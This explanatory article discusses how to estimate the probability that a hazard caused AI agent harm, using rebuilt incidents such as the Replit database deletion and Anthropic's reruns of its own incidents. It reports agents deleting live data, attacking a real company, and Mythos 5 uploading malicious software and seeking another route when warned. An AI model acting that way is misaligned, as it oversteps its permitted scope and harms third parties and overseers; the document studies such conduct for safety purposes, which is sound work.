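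Out of 1,000 runs with the hazard, 180 end in harm. Without the hazard, 10 of the same runs would have ended in harm. Even if all 10 were among the original 180, the hazard was necessary for harm in the other 170, or about 94 percent of the 180. The true share is higher if the hazard prevented harm in some of the 10, and exactly 170 out of 180 if the hazard never prevents harm.

This example is conservative because it pairs the lowest incident rate with the highest control rate. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions, which gives a bound of about 0.99.

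The 0.94 describes harmful sessions in ROGUE-AI's simulations, with the models that the researchers tested. For one of those sessions picked at random, the chance that removing the hazard would have prevented the harm is at least 94 percent. The figure is an average and would be lower for some rebuilds, since most of the harm in the controls came from two rebuilds about online shopping.

### Back to the original event

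Wang and colleagues interpret a supported result only as evidence that the incident can happen today. The 0.94 is not the probability that a shared database caused the Replit deletion. The experiment lacks the original logs and the original model, which heise identifies as Claude 4 Sonnet. That model might have deleted the data by a route that a separate test database would not have blocked.

Replit's remedy is some further evidence about what caused the original deletion. According to its documentation, Replit now keeps development and live databases separate so that test changes do not affect live data, and the company presumably knew more about the incident than outsiders did. But separating the databases is sensible whatever caused the deletion, so the remedy does not establish the cause.

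Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubled risk as a sign that a cause was more likely than not responsible, because a risk ratio of 2 means the probability that it was responsible is at least 0.5. An eighteenfold ratio would easily pass that test, but a court judging the Replit case would need the ratio for Replit's agent under the conditions of that day, rather than for five other models in a simulation.

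Researchers could estimate PN for real deployments by combining experiments with records of ordinary use. Suppose that 40 of 10,000 companies lose data to an agent, and that 30 of the 40 had a shared database. A trial across similar companies suggests that separating all the databases would cut the losses from 40 to 16. The change would do nothing for the 10 companies that had no shared database, so the 24 losses it prevents must be among the other 30. PN is therefore at least 24 / 30, or 0.8. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow such bounds further. For AI agents, the main obstacle is the lack of records of ordinary use.

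The choice of incidents also limits the results. Within each combination of setting and root cause, the researchers first chose the one or two incidents with the strongest evidence, then added others. Well-documented incidents may have clearer causes than the rest. They also covered every combination, including the 14 that contained only one incident, so the mix does not match the catalogue, let alone incidents in practice. The 18 to 33 percent is therefore an average over these rebuilds, not a forecast of how often agents will cause harm.

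### Causes that the control leaves in place

A matched control tests one suspected cause and holds the others constant. A clear result doesn't show that this cause is the only one, or the most important. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, for example, agents caused most of the harm when two factors were present together. If the researchers had varied only one of them, they would have learned nothing about the other.

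The defences that Wang and colleagues tested reveal some of these other causes. When a simulated user had to confirm consequential actions, the five models caused no harm in 135 sessions. In those rebuilds, the missing confirmation was probably as necessary for the harm as the hazard was. Four of the five models also completed a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without it, so it didn't work simply by stopping the agents.

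The researchers also changed single elements in the rebuilds that each model had repeated most reliably:

| Change | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
| User restates the rule | 67–80% |
| A safe method is available | 67–100% |
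| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |

The starting rates are high because the researchers selected rebuilds in which harm was common, so the differences between the rows are more informative. In the Replit rebuild, the most effective note stated that the tests would delete the live database. Across the rebuilds, restating a rule was much less effective. This suggests that many agents caused harm because they did not recognise what a routine action would do. It also suggests that a shared database and an agent's failure to notice it can both contribute to the harm.

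### Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents

A developer can reproduce the original event more closely because it has the transcripts and the models. Anthropic took the records of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents, edited what the model had seen just before a harmful step, and had the same model continue from that point many times.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic tested whether the model's behaviour depended on the target being real or on having permission:

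| What the model saw | Any action against the company | Action beyond reading data or pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | 69% | 21% |
| Added evidence that the company was real | 67% | 17% |
| Added banner forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| Added note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, unlike evidence about reality, which made almost none. If the missing banner is the suspected cause, the lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN) is about 0.67 for any action and 0.90 for the more serious ones. If it is the missing note, the bound is 1. "Unclear authorisation" is too vague to have a single PN, because the value depends on what would have made the authorisation clear.

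Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, responded differently. Hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention that possibility but not less likely to act. Telling it bluntly that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40 percent when given three steps earlier. A label such as "ignored its instructions" would leave out this effect of timing.

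To test whether a working way to quit would have mattered, Anthropic told its internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When this option was available just after the model's target had shut down, the model always quit within four steps. When it was available later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten steps only 40 percent of the time. A quit command would probably have prevented much of the harm this model caused if the model had known about it early enough.

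These experiments come closer to the original causes than ROGUE-AI's, but they begin partway through a run. The model has already read its own earlier decisions, so some of its later behaviour may come from continuing what it had started. In the longer continuations, another model also had to invent the responses of outside systems.

Anthropic therefore also built simulations that started from the beginning. In 150 runs of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. This is evidence that the models differ, but it does not show what caused the original incidents, because every model faced a task with no permitted solution.

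The exercise also differs from the incidents in ways that ROGUE-AI's conditions would rule out. It had a stated scope, which the original instructions lacked, and an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models that did harm said they believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic therefore warns against taking the absolute rates at face value.

The simulations still corrected one tentative inference from the original cases. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, a pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. In the simulations, Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, did severe harm in 22 percent of runs, far less often than Mythos 5.

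Anthropic also used a matched control to study training. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained a second branch with more exercises in respecting limits, including some that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. On a 1-to-10 scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the second branch averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Because both came from the same partly trained version, this is better evidence about training than a comparison of two released models. Anthropic does not report rerunning the original incident with the second branch, so it is unknown whether the extra exercises would have stopped the upload.
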